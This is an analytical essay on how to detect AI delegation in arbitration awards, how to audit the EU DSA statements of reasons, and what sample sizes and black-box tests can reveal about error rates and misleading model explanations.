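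The health authority replied that AI use is not among the listed grounds and that nobody had produced expert evidence of it. Sheehan agreed with the first point but treated delegation as a breach of the agreed procedure. On the second, he needed only to decide what was more likely than not, and anyone could see that the reference numbers led to the wrong cases. He inferred that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

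The breach also had to be serious. Sheehan found that it was, because the invented cases were central to the reasoning and Jeanniot might have changed his mind if he had checked them. Sheehan said that minor AI use, or a false reference on a less important issue, might not justify annulment.

Sheehan added that a court with wider powers, such as an appeal court, might uphold a decision despite this kind of fault if it found no error in the result, but an annulment judge cannot. Because he had no power to decide for himself whether the claim was out of time, he ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator. The new arbitrator could reach the same result using real authorities, but might not, since Sheehan was told that another arbitrator had already decided the same issue differently.

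### What invented citations prove

Jeanniot gave a different account to *Global Arbitration Review*, a trade publication. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, he said he had drafted the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, without meaning to change the substance of his reasoning. He admitted he had not checked what it gave him.

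If this is true, he reached the result himself and then delegated only the search for support, so the invented cases could not have led him to it. Judges and lawyers often look for authorities after forming a view, and people seldom object when the authorities are real. The false references are strong evidence that nobody checked them, but much weaker evidence that software decided the case.

Schafler, Howie and colleagues (2026), in *Superior Court of Québec*, describe the authorities as "likely generated" by AI, a safer conclusion than Judge Sheehan's finding of delegation. Sheehan could perhaps have reached the same result on the narrower ground that Jeanniot, the arbitrator, owed the parties reasons he had examined himself and signed some he had not examined.

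If the tool had returned the Court of Appeal's real judgment on the 120-day clause, Jeanniot could have added it without reading it, and the award would probably have survived. An arbitrator could also give both sides' submissions to a language model, adopt its answer without thinking, and then check every case it cited, so that the losing party would have no false reference to find.

| Who decided | Authorities are real | Authorities are invented |
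|---|---|---|
| The arbitrator | Nothing suspicious in the citations | A database search exposes them |
| The software | Nothing suspicious in the citations | A database search exposes them |

The two rows are the same because checking citations doesn't show who made the decision. Mayer Brown notes that such a check takes minutes on standard databases. Finding out who decided could require the arbitrator's drafts, the instructions given to the software and a reliable record of when each was written. The arbitrator's duty of secrecy, which Sheehan used to argue against delegation, makes this evidence harder to obtain. US courts are also reluctant to let parties question arbitrators about their thinking. In *Hoeft v. MVL Group* (2003), a federal appeals court held that a losing party should not have been allowed to do so.

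Checking citations is still worthwhile because an arbitrator who expects the losing side to look up every case has good reason to read the cases first, and may discover that the law is different. But software that searches a real database before citing anything would remove the most obvious warning sign, invented cases, while leaving the arbitrator just as free to delegate the decision.

A court elsewhere might have upheld the same award. In England, as Mayer Brown explains, an arbitrator who introduces invented authorities without letting the parties comment may breach the duty of fairness. But the challenger must also show substantial injustice, meaning that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion otherwise. The health authority could have argued that the real law on notice periods led to the same result. If a party's lawyers had supplied the invented cases, an opponent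 who failed to check them during the arbitration could lose the right to object later.

A French court could set aside an award that AI effectively decided, on the ground that the arbitrator had not carried out the task the parties set. The Quebec ruling may also influence courts asked to enforce foreign awards. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, compares the procedural ground in Quebec with one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing such awards. The FAA's four grounds do not include a general breach of the agreed procedure, so an American challenger would have to argue that an arbitrator who delegated a decision had misbehaved or exceeded their powers.

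### The challenge in LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia made that argument in a dispute with Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. In January 2025, an arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association ruled for Valve. The association had not yet launched its AI arbitrator, and nobody had agreed to let software draft the award. LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside in his *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, partly because the arbitrator had combined his claim with those of 22 other people.

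The evidence of AI use was circumstantial. *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, from SVAMC, an arbitration centre in Silicon Valley, reports that the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas holidays. LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip. This is all weak evidence, since people who don't use AI also rush to finish work before a holiday.

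The award itself provided somewhat better evidence. According to *Iffy Claim* (2025), a post on the US law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, LaPaglia's lawyers said the award contained uncited claims that nobody had made in the arbitration. One was that the gaming platform Roblox had done well with horror elements, and others concerned cloud gaming and competition from China. A reviewer with the record could check whether the arbitrator had gone outside it, but a person can also do that without AI, by browsing the web or relying on memory. The lawyers also insisted in the petition that Roblox had no horror elements, although the platform hosts many user-made horror games.

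A law clerk then asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that AI probably had. A language model's guess about who wrote a paragraph is poor evidence. Valve pointed out that the answer concerned one paragraph of a long award. It also said that LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration had recently been sanctioned for submitting invented cases, and that the petition misquoted a case from 1853.

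The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without examining any of this. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the FAA does not by itself give federal courts the power to hear these cases. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), a judge also cannot base jurisdiction on the subject of the original dispute. LaPaglia therefore needed another basis for jurisdiction, but Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the amount at stake did not reach the $75,000 required for disputes between citizens of different states.

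*LaPaglia* is therefore no authority on whether American arbitrators may delegate their work to AI. It suggests, though, that people with small claims may struggle to get a federal court to decide the question. Those who sued in federal court before going to arbitration are better placed, because the Supreme Court held in *Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties* (2026) that a federal court that pauses a lawsuit for arbitration can later confirm or set aside the award (Feliu, *Feliu Case Summaries June 2026*, 2026). Others may have to go to a state court.

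### Whether courts can enforce an award made by AI alone

Some companies sell arbitration in which software issues the award without meaningful human review. If both parties knowingly choose this, there is no secret delegation. The difficulty arises if the loser refuses to pay and the winner asks a court to confirm the award.

Evans argues that a US court would have to refuse. He starts from the principle that a statute keeps the meaning it had when Congress passed it. A 1910 law dictionary defined an arbitrator as a private, disinterested "person", and other dictionaries of the period had similar definitions. The FAA also lets arbitrators summon witnesses to "attend before them", a phrase that fits poorly with uploading testimony to a computer.

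Evans mistakenly writes that section 9 requires awards to be "signed by the arbitrators". Those words come from section 7 and concern witness summonses. The mistake does not ruin his argument, since a summons also needs someone to sign it.

Evans relies mainly on the list of grounds in section 10. These cover faults such as bribery, secret favouritism and misconduct, which software cannot commit, at least in the ordinary sense of those words. The Act would leave the losing party with no remedy for some of the most likely faults, such as inventing evidence or treating one kind of claimant worse because of the software's training data. Evans calls this a "vacatur gap".

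That gap is probably narrower than he suggests. The first ground covers awards obtained by fraud, including fraud by a party, so a builder who tampered with the software or forged the engineer's report could still lose the award. A court could also find that the software had exceeded its powers by ordering a payment the contract forbade, without deciding whether the software understood the contract. The gap is wider for bias and for evidence that the software ignored. Human arbitrators already make plain legal errors with little risk of correction.

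Evans also relies on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they read a vast new power into a statute. This argument is less persuasive because the doctrine mainly restrains government agencies, and two companies that choose software to settle a billing dispute are not exercising a power that Congress gave to an agency.

The opposing view is based on party autonomy. Evans singles out the arguments of the law professor Imre Szalai, which he calls purposivist because they interpret a law by its purpose. On this view, the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) is supposed to make courts honour arbitration agreements. If two construction companies understand the risks and want a cheap answer from software, a court that refuses to enforce that answer lets the loser escape the bargain. The legislators of 1925 also had no reason to consider whether to exclude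 software.

Evans argues that parties can agree on how to arbitrate, but their agreement cannot turn something else into arbitration. The FAA would not enforce a coin flip, he says, however clearly the parties had chosen it. Software that reads and responds to both sides' submissions is not quite like a coin flip, but the example shows that consent needs some limit. Evans cites a survey of eleven jurisdictions that found none whose law clearly provides for a robot arbitrator. Portugal and the Netherlands expressly require arbitrators to be natural persons, as does France in domestic cases.

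Consent is also much stronger in some contracts than in others. Two companies with lawyers may bargain over the choice of software, while an online store's customer usually accepts the terms as written. LaPaglia's agreement with Valve provided for "a neutral arbitrator" and a written statement of reasons. This is hard to read as consent to a decision by software, so the argument from consent would count against enforcing such a decision.

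Evans would leave the choice to Congress, with new rules on informed consent, explainability, bias, accountability and judicial review. Legislation could let courts set aside an AI award for biased training data or invented evidence. Since *Hall Street*, parties cannot add those grounds to the FAA's by agreement.

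## What comparing many short justifications can show

A judge asked to set aside an arbitral award sees only that award. Most awards never become public, so nobody can compare a hundred awards by the same arbitrator, or drafted by the same software, to see whether they all contain the same paragraph. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes this kind of comparison possible for decisions by online platforms. It requires platforms to publish their reasons whenever they restrict what a user has posted, for example by removing a photo or suspending an account.

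### A public database of reasons

Article 17 of the Act requires the platform to send the affected user a "statement of reasons". Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, list what it must contain:

- the restriction, including where and for how long it applies;
- the facts behind it, including whether someone reported the content or the platform found it;
- whether the platform used automated tools to detect the content or decide what to do about it;
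- the law or contract term that the content broke, and why;
- how the user can contest the decision.

Under Article 24(5), platforms must also send each statement, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission launched in September 2023. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission leaves out the ways to contest a decision because they matter only to the user. The database does not contain the restricted content either.

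The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3,804,771,378 statements for the 180 days to early September 2026, or about 245 a second. They came from 367 platforms, which marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The violation they reported most often was "other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

In January 2024, each statement had 33 fields about the decision, according to Kaushal and colleagues. Platforms filled in 23 of them by choosing from fixed lists and the other 10 in their own words. Only eight fields were always compulsory, and only one of those, for the facts and circumstances, allowed free text.

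*Record Sufficiency* compares this format with ten questions that a decision record should answer. The fields answer four fully and two partly. They don't show why the matter was open to doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether someone else could reach the same result, or how to challenge it.

### What the audits found

Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million statements that platforms submitted over ten days in November 2023. They found that Facebook had cited a violation of "sections 3.2 of our terms of service" in every statement based on its terms, and had cited the same clause even for content it had labelled illegal. A user who saw only one statement could not have discovered this, and the reason would have looked fairly specific because it cited a clause.

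The descriptions of facts were no better. Google Shopping, which submitted more than half of all statements, used the same general paragraph in 99.5% of its own. In 98.5% of its statements, TikTok gave only the fact that it had acted on its own investigation. The AliExpress marketplace was more specific, telling one seller, for example, that the brand name selected for a product was wrong. Platforms can therefore give useful reasons in bulk, at least for product listings. Users may have received more detail than the public statements contain, because platforms must remove personal data before submitting them.

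*Record Sufficiency* later examined 25 statements, each from a different platform. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. A language model graded the statements and the author checked its grades. One statement per platform is too few to estimate what share of the billions of statements is vague, but the results suggest that the problem extends well beyond Facebook and TikTok.

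Auditors can also compare the database with the transparency reports in which platforms must periodically summarise their moderation. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) makes this comparison for eight large social media platforms, using all 353 million statements they submitted in the database's first 100 days. The reports and the database covered partly different periods, but some differences in reported automation were too large for that to be a likely explanation.

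| Platform | Automation in the transparency report | Automation in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 94% of removals | No fully automated decisions |
| Instagram | 98% of removals | No fully automated decisions |
| TikTok | 45% of removals, excluding adverts | 95% |
| X | 36.5% of actions on content, 74.3% of actions on accounts | None of any kind |

Facebook and Instagram may have used a different definition. Their owner, Meta, may have called the decisions "partially automated" because it has people check how accurate its tools are in general. The Commission had not defined the decision process clearly enough to rule this out.

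X's statements are harder to explain. X reported about 2.05 million moderation actions over 54 days in its transparency report, but submitted only 466,400 statements in the database's first 100 days. It labelled 99.8% of the affected content as synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, and claimed to have always acted on the day the content was created.

Both sources come from the platforms, so they can agree and still be wrong. If they conflict, at least one is wrong or they use different definitions. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) cites a warning from the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, that transparency reports often underrepresent platforms' dealings with law enforcement.

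The Commission has since imposed a common format on the transparency reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first reports in this format with 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. All eight platforms still had data quality problems. X submitted a few statements on four of the first 56 days and none on the others, and its median delay over the six months was 30.9 days. TikTok submitted nothing on 36 days. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

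### What stays hidden without the content

None of these audits could establish whether a platform was right to remove a particular post, because the auditors could not see the post. The missing content also makes broader patterns hard to interpret. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion statements from the months around the June 2024 European elections to see whether the eight platforms had changed their moderation. They found no significant change, but could not tell whether the platforms had made no changes or the database's structure had hidden them.

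The categories add to this uncertainty because they overlap. A platform can file a removed nude photo under "pornography or sexualized content" or under "scope of platform service", which also covers nudity. In their 2023 audit, Trujillo and colleagues warned that nobody could tell whether two decisions had different labels because the content differed or because the platforms reported it differently.

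The database also contains no statements about posts that platforms leave up, so an auditor cannot use it to calculate what share of reported posts a platform removes. Article 40 of the Act lets approved researchers request more data from the largest platforms, but Trujillo and colleagues note that researchers have faced substantial barriers to using it.

Better forms alone would not solve the problem. *Record Sufficiency* reports tests on invented records in which a complete but false record passed every automatic check.

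### Why reversal rates are not error rates

The DSA also provides for reviewers who do see the content. Under Article 21, users can take a dispute to a certified independent body outside the courts. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. It asks the platform for the content and decides whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. Users pay nothing. Platforms must engage in good faith but do not have to accept the result.

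Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714, or 59%. In another 7,378 cases, the platform did not provide the content and the centre decided for the user by default.

These default decisions show only that the platform failed to send the content. If the centre had seen everything, it might have agreed with the platform in every default case, making the reversal rate 17%, or disagreed in every one, making it 88%. The reviewed cases can't reliably show where in this range the true rate lies, because they depend on what platforms chose to send or were able to find. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but was able to review fewer than 150, and it disagreed with the platform in 35% of the cases it reviewed.

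The 59% also depends heavily on who complained and about what. Nearly half of the reviewed cases concerned alleged hate speech that a platform had left up, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. Without those 1,433 cases, the rate would be 48%. Three civil society organisations brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up. They were partly collecting evidence of wider problems, so they had little reason to submit borderline posts. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* gives a reversal rate of 52% for more than 1,800 cases reviewed by the Act's dispute bodies.

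Even if platforms supplied the content in every dispute, the reversal rate would not equal their error rate, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 10,000 of them (1%) wrongly. If users appeal 1 in 100 of the wrong removals and 1 in 10,000 of the correct ones, the dispute body receives 100 justified appeals and 99 unjustified ones. It reverses about half the decisions it reviews, although 99% of the platform's decisions were right.

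Selection can also make a platform look better than it is. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) links users' awareness of their right to dispute a decision to how prominently platforms mention it. Users with excellent cases who never learn about the centre won't appear in its figures.

### How many decisions to re-examine

To measure an error rate, a reviewer has to pick decisions at random instead of waiting for complaints. If 1% of all decisions are wrong, each decision picked has a 99% chance of being correct. The chance that 50 are all correct is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the reviewer has about a 39% chance of finding at least one error. With 300 decisions, this rises to about 95%.

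| True error rate | Chance of finding an error in 50 decisions | Chance of finding an error in 300 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

These figures barely depend on how many decisions the platform makes. A random sample of 300 decisions is about as informative for a total of 3.8 billion as for 100,000.

If the reviewer finds no errors in 300 decisions, the true error rate may still be above zero. At a rate of 1%, a sample of this size would contain no errors about 5% of the time, and at higher rates this would happen less often. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of decisions gives nearly the same answer, so if the reviewer finds no errors in 50 decisions, the upper bound is about 6%.

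This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer misses half of them, a platform's 1% error rate appears to be 0.5%, and the chance of finding any error in 300 decisions falls to 78%. A reviewer who has only the database cannot do this check, because it requires the posts.

A good overall result can also conceal serious problems for a small group. Suppose 2% of a platform's decisions concern posts in one minority language, and a fifth of those are wrong because the platform's software handles the language badly. If all other decisions are right, the overall error rate is only 0.4%, and a random sample of 300 decisions has a 30% chance of containing no errors. A reviewer who saw such a sample would correctly report that fewer than 1% of all decisions are wrong, but that report would not help speakers of the minority language.

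Such a sample contains only about six decisions in that language. Even if all six were right, the upper bound on the group's error rate would be 39%. The reviewer needs a separate sample of 300 decisions from the group, about 60 of which would be wrong.

Drawing that sample requires knowing which decisions belong to the group. In the database's first 100 days, none of the eight social media platforms filled in the optional field for the content's language, according to Trujillo and colleagues. One sign that language matters is that Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 84% of the cases it reviewed from the Slovak organisation digiQ. Most of digiQ's disputes were about hate speech in Slovak that platforms' automated filters had missed or that platforms had not assessed at all. But digiQ chose those posts, so the figure is not an error rate for Slovak.

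### Comparing matched cases

A reviewer can check whether a decision-maker treats like cases alike by looking for matched cases, which are the same in everything that should affect the decision but differ in something that should not. For the lender with the points table, one pair may be enough. Two applicants with 60 points for payment history, 30 for debt and 50 for account age should both be refused. If one got a loan, either the lender made a mistake or something outside the table affected the result.

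Most decision-makers do not publish such an exact rule, so a reviewer needs many pairs. Suppose a reviewer pairs 200 loan applicants from the north of a city with 200 from the south whose files are otherwise alike. In 160 pairs, both applicants get the same result. In 30 of the other 40, the lender refuses only the northern applicant, and in 10 it refuses only the southern applicant. If location made no difference, each of these 40 pairs would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 450 tries.

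Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this does not prove that the lender used location. Northern applicants might more often have irregular incomes, which the lender may be entitled to consider but did not record in the files. The test doesn't show which decision in a pair was wrong either, since the lender may have been too generous to the southern applicants. The reviewer does know that the recorded factors do not account for the difference, and can ask the lender what does, add that factor, and match the applicants again.

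Even if the reviewer finds no difference, the lender might be making the same mistake in both parts of the city. Matching people on an effect of unfair treatment can also hide that treatment. For example, if a platform has wrongly removed more posts by one group, members of that group will have more past violations on their accounts. A reviewer who compares only users with the same number of past violations will treat those wrongful removals as a legitimate reason for harsher decisions.

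Nobody can build properly matched pairs from the DSA database alone. Two Facebook statements citing section 3.2 look identical, but one post might be a death threat and the other a holiday photo. A reviewer with access to the system that made the decisions could create pairs by changing one detail of a file. If the system is a language model, the reviewer would first have to submit the unchanged file several times, because the model's answer may vary even when the file stays the same.

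## Testing explanations computed from a model's inputs and outputs

A numerical model, such as one that calculates a credit score, normally gives the same output every time for the same file, unlike a language model. If a reviewer with black-box access changes one detail in the file and the output changes, the edit must be the cause. The reviewer can therefore test an explanation against the model itself. How much this establishes depends on whether the reviewer is allowed to choose which cases to submit and whether the company answers truthfully.

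### Three ways to test an explanation

The simplest test is to change the factor the explanation names, such as the borrower's debt score, and see whether the output changes. The reviewer can also change factors the explanation left out. For example, if changing only the postcode ever reverses a decision, the model uses postcodes.

An unchanged output is weaker evidence. Under the "either" rule, removing one adverse factor changes nothing if the other remains, although each alone is enough for a refusal. A postcode may also matter only to applicants near the pass mark, so the reviewer has to repeat the test on many files. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022), a theoretical study of auditing, gives the number needed. If a share ε of all pairs of files that differ only in the tested factor would show a difference in output, about (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) random pairs will reveal one with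 probability 1 − δ. For a share of 1% and a probability of 95%, that is 300 pairs.

A reviewer can also check a counterfactual such as "With 50 points for debt, you would have got the loan" with one query. But many counterfactual tools are supposed to find the smallest change that works, and it is harder to verify that no smaller change exists. The borrower could also reach 160 points by gaining about 6.7 on each of the three factors. Measured as a straight-line distance, that change is only 11.5 points, while gaining 20 points for debt alone is a change of 20.

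Yadav and colleagues suggest that a reviewer look for closer alternatives by drawing random profiles that are no further from the applicant than the claimed counterfactual. If the model approves one, the reviewer takes it as the new candidate and searches again within its smaller distance from the applicant. They warn that this may not always work well. With many inputs, the approved profiles can fill such a small part of the search area that random draws miss them.

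A company can also pick a convenient counterfactual that passes the one-query check. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a public dataset of German bank customers. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) warns that a bank could hide discrimination by choosing which counterfactual to give.

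The remaining test measures how often a simple account of the model agrees with the model on similar cases. This is the account's fidelity. Let f be the lender's model, g the simple account, and R the region of similar cases that the account covers. Then:

fidelity = Pr[ g(x′) = f(x′), given that x′ is in R ]

Here x′ is an applicant drawn at random. If the reviewer checks 200 applicants in the region and the account correctly predicts the lender's decision for 180 of them, the estimated fidelity is 90%.

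LIME, one of the tools in the 2023 credit evaluation, looks for a simple account that agrees with the model near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. The software makes thousands of altered copies of one file, asks the model for its output on each, and fits a linear formula with only a few factors. It chooses the formula's weights to make this sum small:

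Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original file, so the formula has to be most accurate near the case it explains. The factors with the largest weights in the formula become the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The model correctly classified 94% of new messages from the same collection, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". LIME is good at finding this kind of problem because the developers wanted to know about it.

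The LIME paper also warns that there may be no linear formula that is faithful to the model if the model is strongly non-linear even near the case. It suggests showing users an estimate of the formula's fidelity, which LIME would calculate from its altered copies of the case. Some of these copies may resemble no real applicant. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the formula involves several sources of uncertainty, which users should not overlook.

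High fidelity can be misleading. If a lender refuses 90% of the people in a region, the account "it refuses everyone" has a fidelity of 90% but doesn't explain why some people are refused and others aren't. Suppose another lender decides on 1,000 applications and refuses everyone with fewer than 50 points for debt, plus 40 other people because of their postcode. The account "it refuses people with fewer than 50 points for debt" agrees with the lender in 960 cases, a fidelity of 96%, but it misses all 40 postcode refusals, which could be relevant to a discrimination claim.

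### A different excuse for each person

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a club bouncer with a company that explains its decisions online. The bouncer turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them a different reason, such as their white shoes. The reason seems to fit because the person is wearing white shoes and cannot get in.

A company can use software to systematically hide its use of a forbidden factor. After its real model uses that factor to decide a case, the company finds a substitute model that uses only permitted factors and gives the same answer for that person. It then explains the substitute as if it were the real model. Substitutes are easy to find because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no models based on permitted factors agree with the real decision about any one person.

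Le Merrer and Trédan show how a company can hide its use of a forbidden factor with a decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests to each case. The company deletes every test that involves a forbidden factor and keeps the branch that the person receiving the explanation would have followed. In their example, a club turns away guests in disguise if they are 60 or older. The club can tell a disguised 62-year-old that the disguise was the reason, although a 49-year-old in the same disguise would get in.

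Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can tell from one decision and its explanation whether the explanation hides the use of a forbidden factor. A reviewer can detect this by finding what they call an incoherent pair, two cases that match on every permitted factor but get different decisions. At least one such pair exists if the model's decisions depend on a forbidden factor, and none exists if they don't, so a reviewer who could submit every possible input would always find out whether they do.

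The proof relies on a strict idea of explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan assume that if debt explains a refusal, the lender must refuse everyone with that level of debt. Under this assumption, two people can expose a lie by comparing letters if the lender refused one because of their 30 points for debt but accepted the other with the same number.

An ordinary refusal letter that cites debt does not mean that the lender refuses everyone with the same debt score. The lender in the loan example accepts some people with 30 points for debt if their payment history is good enough. Two applicants with different outcomes would show that something outside the points table mattered only if they matched on debt, payment history and account age.

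The reviewer also needs to know which factors the company is allowed to use. If an allowed factor, such as shopping data that reveals gender, is a close substitute for a forbidden one, the model can discriminate without producing any incoherent pairs.

To see how hard the pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on data about 1,000 German bank customers. They treated four factors as forbidden, following earlier work on discrimination. For each network, they took 50 customers, replaced the forbidden factors in each customer's file with those of each of the other 49 in turn, and counted how often the decision changed.

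| Replaced factors | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding a change |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

The last column uses the same calculation as for finding errors in a random sample of decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers, including 160 for all four factors and 2,555 for sex and personal status.

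Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user could hardly detect the deception. This is a fair conclusion, especially since a company can block anyone who submits too many queries. But a regulator with the power to demand answers could easily submit a few hundred pairs. Users could also pool what they see. Le Merrer and Trédan mention researchers who studied Uber's surge pricing by running 43 accounts at once. The figures in the table come from networks that nobody designed to discriminate, and a model that discriminated more heavily would probably be easier to catch.

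### Auditing from past decisions alone

Pooling works less well for checking the explanations themselves. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor that cannot submit its own cases, such as a charity that collects decision letters from loan applicants. The auditor sees a random sample of cases, with the company's decision and explanation for each.

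Each explanation consists of a simple rule and the region of similar cases it covers. For example, the lender might claim to refuse everyone with 20 to 40 points for debt and 50 to 70 for payment history. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad, meaning the rule is wrong for more than a chosen share γ of the cases in its region. To check one explanation, the auditor needs other cases from the same region.

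Let λ be the smallest share of all cases that any of the explanations covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases the auditor needs can grow almost in proportion to 1/λ. More exactly, for any auditing method there is some model and some set of explanations on which a smaller sample gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time. They also describe a method that gives an accurate estimate with high probability from a sample of roughly this size, ignoring logarithmic factors:

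1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

Here ε₁ is the tolerated relative error in the threshold γ, and ε₂ is the tolerated error in the estimated share of bad explanations. Halving λ doubles the second term. If every explanation covers 1% of cases, 10,000 letters will include about 100 from each region. If an explanation covers one case in a million, there is only about a 1% chance that 10,000 letters will include another case from its region.

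Regions shrink quickly as the number of inputs grows. Suppose half of all applicants count as similar to the borrower on any one input, and the inputs are unrelated. With 10 inputs, about one applicant in 1,000 is similar on all of them. With 20 inputs, it is about one in a million. With 40, it is about one in a trillion, and far fewer than a trillion people have ever lived. Real inputs are often related, since people with similar incomes often have similar debts, so real regions would shrink more slowly.

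Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give a more careful example in which the cases lie on three nested spheres and the model gives a different answer on the middle sphere than on the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers no more than 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, 3^(1−d) is less than one case in a billion.

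The lower limit describes the worst case, so a particular lender's explanations might be easier to audit. The theorems don't cover SHAP, because its contributions do not come with a region or a rule. Passing the audit would not rule out a misleading explanation, since an explanation can mislead even when it has high fidelity.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations of complex models are trustworthy, and that only an auditor with more access could. Black-box access would help a great deal, because a reviewer could submit cases from inside a region instead of waiting for them to turn up. A standard statistical bound, which Yadav and colleagues use for a similar check, shows that 738 random cases from the region are enough to measure fidelity to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. But the cases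 have to resemble real applicants, and the company has to answer with the model it really uses.

### What truthful counterfactuals make easier

Yadav and colleagues reach a much more optimistic result because they assume that the company's explanations are true and ask how much faster an auditor can then discover whether the model uses a particular factor.

For a linear model, one closest counterfactual is enough to show the relative weights of the inputs. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold, much as the lender does with its points table. The shortest path to a straight boundary is at right angles to it, and following that path changes each input in proportion to its weight. The borrower's closest counterfactual adds about 6.7 points to each of the three factors, so the lender weights all three equally. If the lender also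 gave weight to some measure of the borrower's neighbourhood, the counterfactual would change that measure too.

The more natural counterfactual, "with 50 points for debt", changes only one factor, so it would not do this. A law that lets companies provide any true counterfactual therefore gives auditors much less than a law that requires the closest one.

Other explanations reduce the number of queries less in theory but can still reduce it a lot in practice. Yadav and colleagues tested decision trees with explanations that listed the questions used to decide each case. On a dataset of credit card defaults, with trees up to 15 questions deep, the auditor needed 54 queries on average to find that the tree used the customer's sex. Without explanations, submitting random pairs took 905 queries. On forest data, the tree used the feature of interest so often that random pairs took only nine queries,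 and explanations reduced this to two.

These results are consistent with the other paper's, because Yadav and colleagues assume in their main results that the explanations are true, while Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask how to find out whether they are. Yadav and colleagues also discuss a company that lies by answering every query from a different model that would pass the audit, which no auditor can detect from the answers.

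If the company gives true decisions but may give false explanations, the auditor can try to verify the explanations first, though this may not be worthwhile. Anchors, for example, are explanations that describe a region where the model nearly always gives the same answer. Checking an anchor's claimed accuracy to within 1% takes on the order of 10,000 cases, while discovering a factor that matters in 1% of random pairs takes on the order of 100 pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring anchors when the company is likely to lie.

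### What feature attributions cannot show

An honestly computed feature attribution can also fail to answer the question a borrower cares about. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, two common properties. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the factors add up to the difference between the model's output for the borrower and its average output for a comparison group. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate effect for each factor, the contribution it assigns to a factor depends only on that factor's effect. SHAP, the software for estimating Shapley values, has both properties.

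The problem already appears with a single factor. Suppose three lenders look only at debt points, and each has a model that estimates the chance of approval:

| Debt points | Lender A | Lender B | Lender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 30 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 80 | 80% | 100% | 90% |

The borrower has 30 points, and the comparison group is one person with 40 points and one with 80. All three models give the borrower a 30% chance and the comparison group an average of 60%. Debt is the only factor, so completeness requires it to account for the whole difference, and its contribution is −30 percentage points in every case. Yet gaining 10 points would help the borrower with lender A, hurt the borrower with lender B and make no difference with lender C.

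Bilodeau and colleagues show that such models exist for any person and any factor under two mild conditions. The comparison group must include values outside the range of changes under consideration, and the type of model must be flexible enough to change slope where needed, as ordinary neural networks are. Suppose a reviewer uses only the attribution to decide whether a higher value would help. The reviewer's guaranteed success rates on models where it would help and on models where it would not can add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves, with 50% on each.

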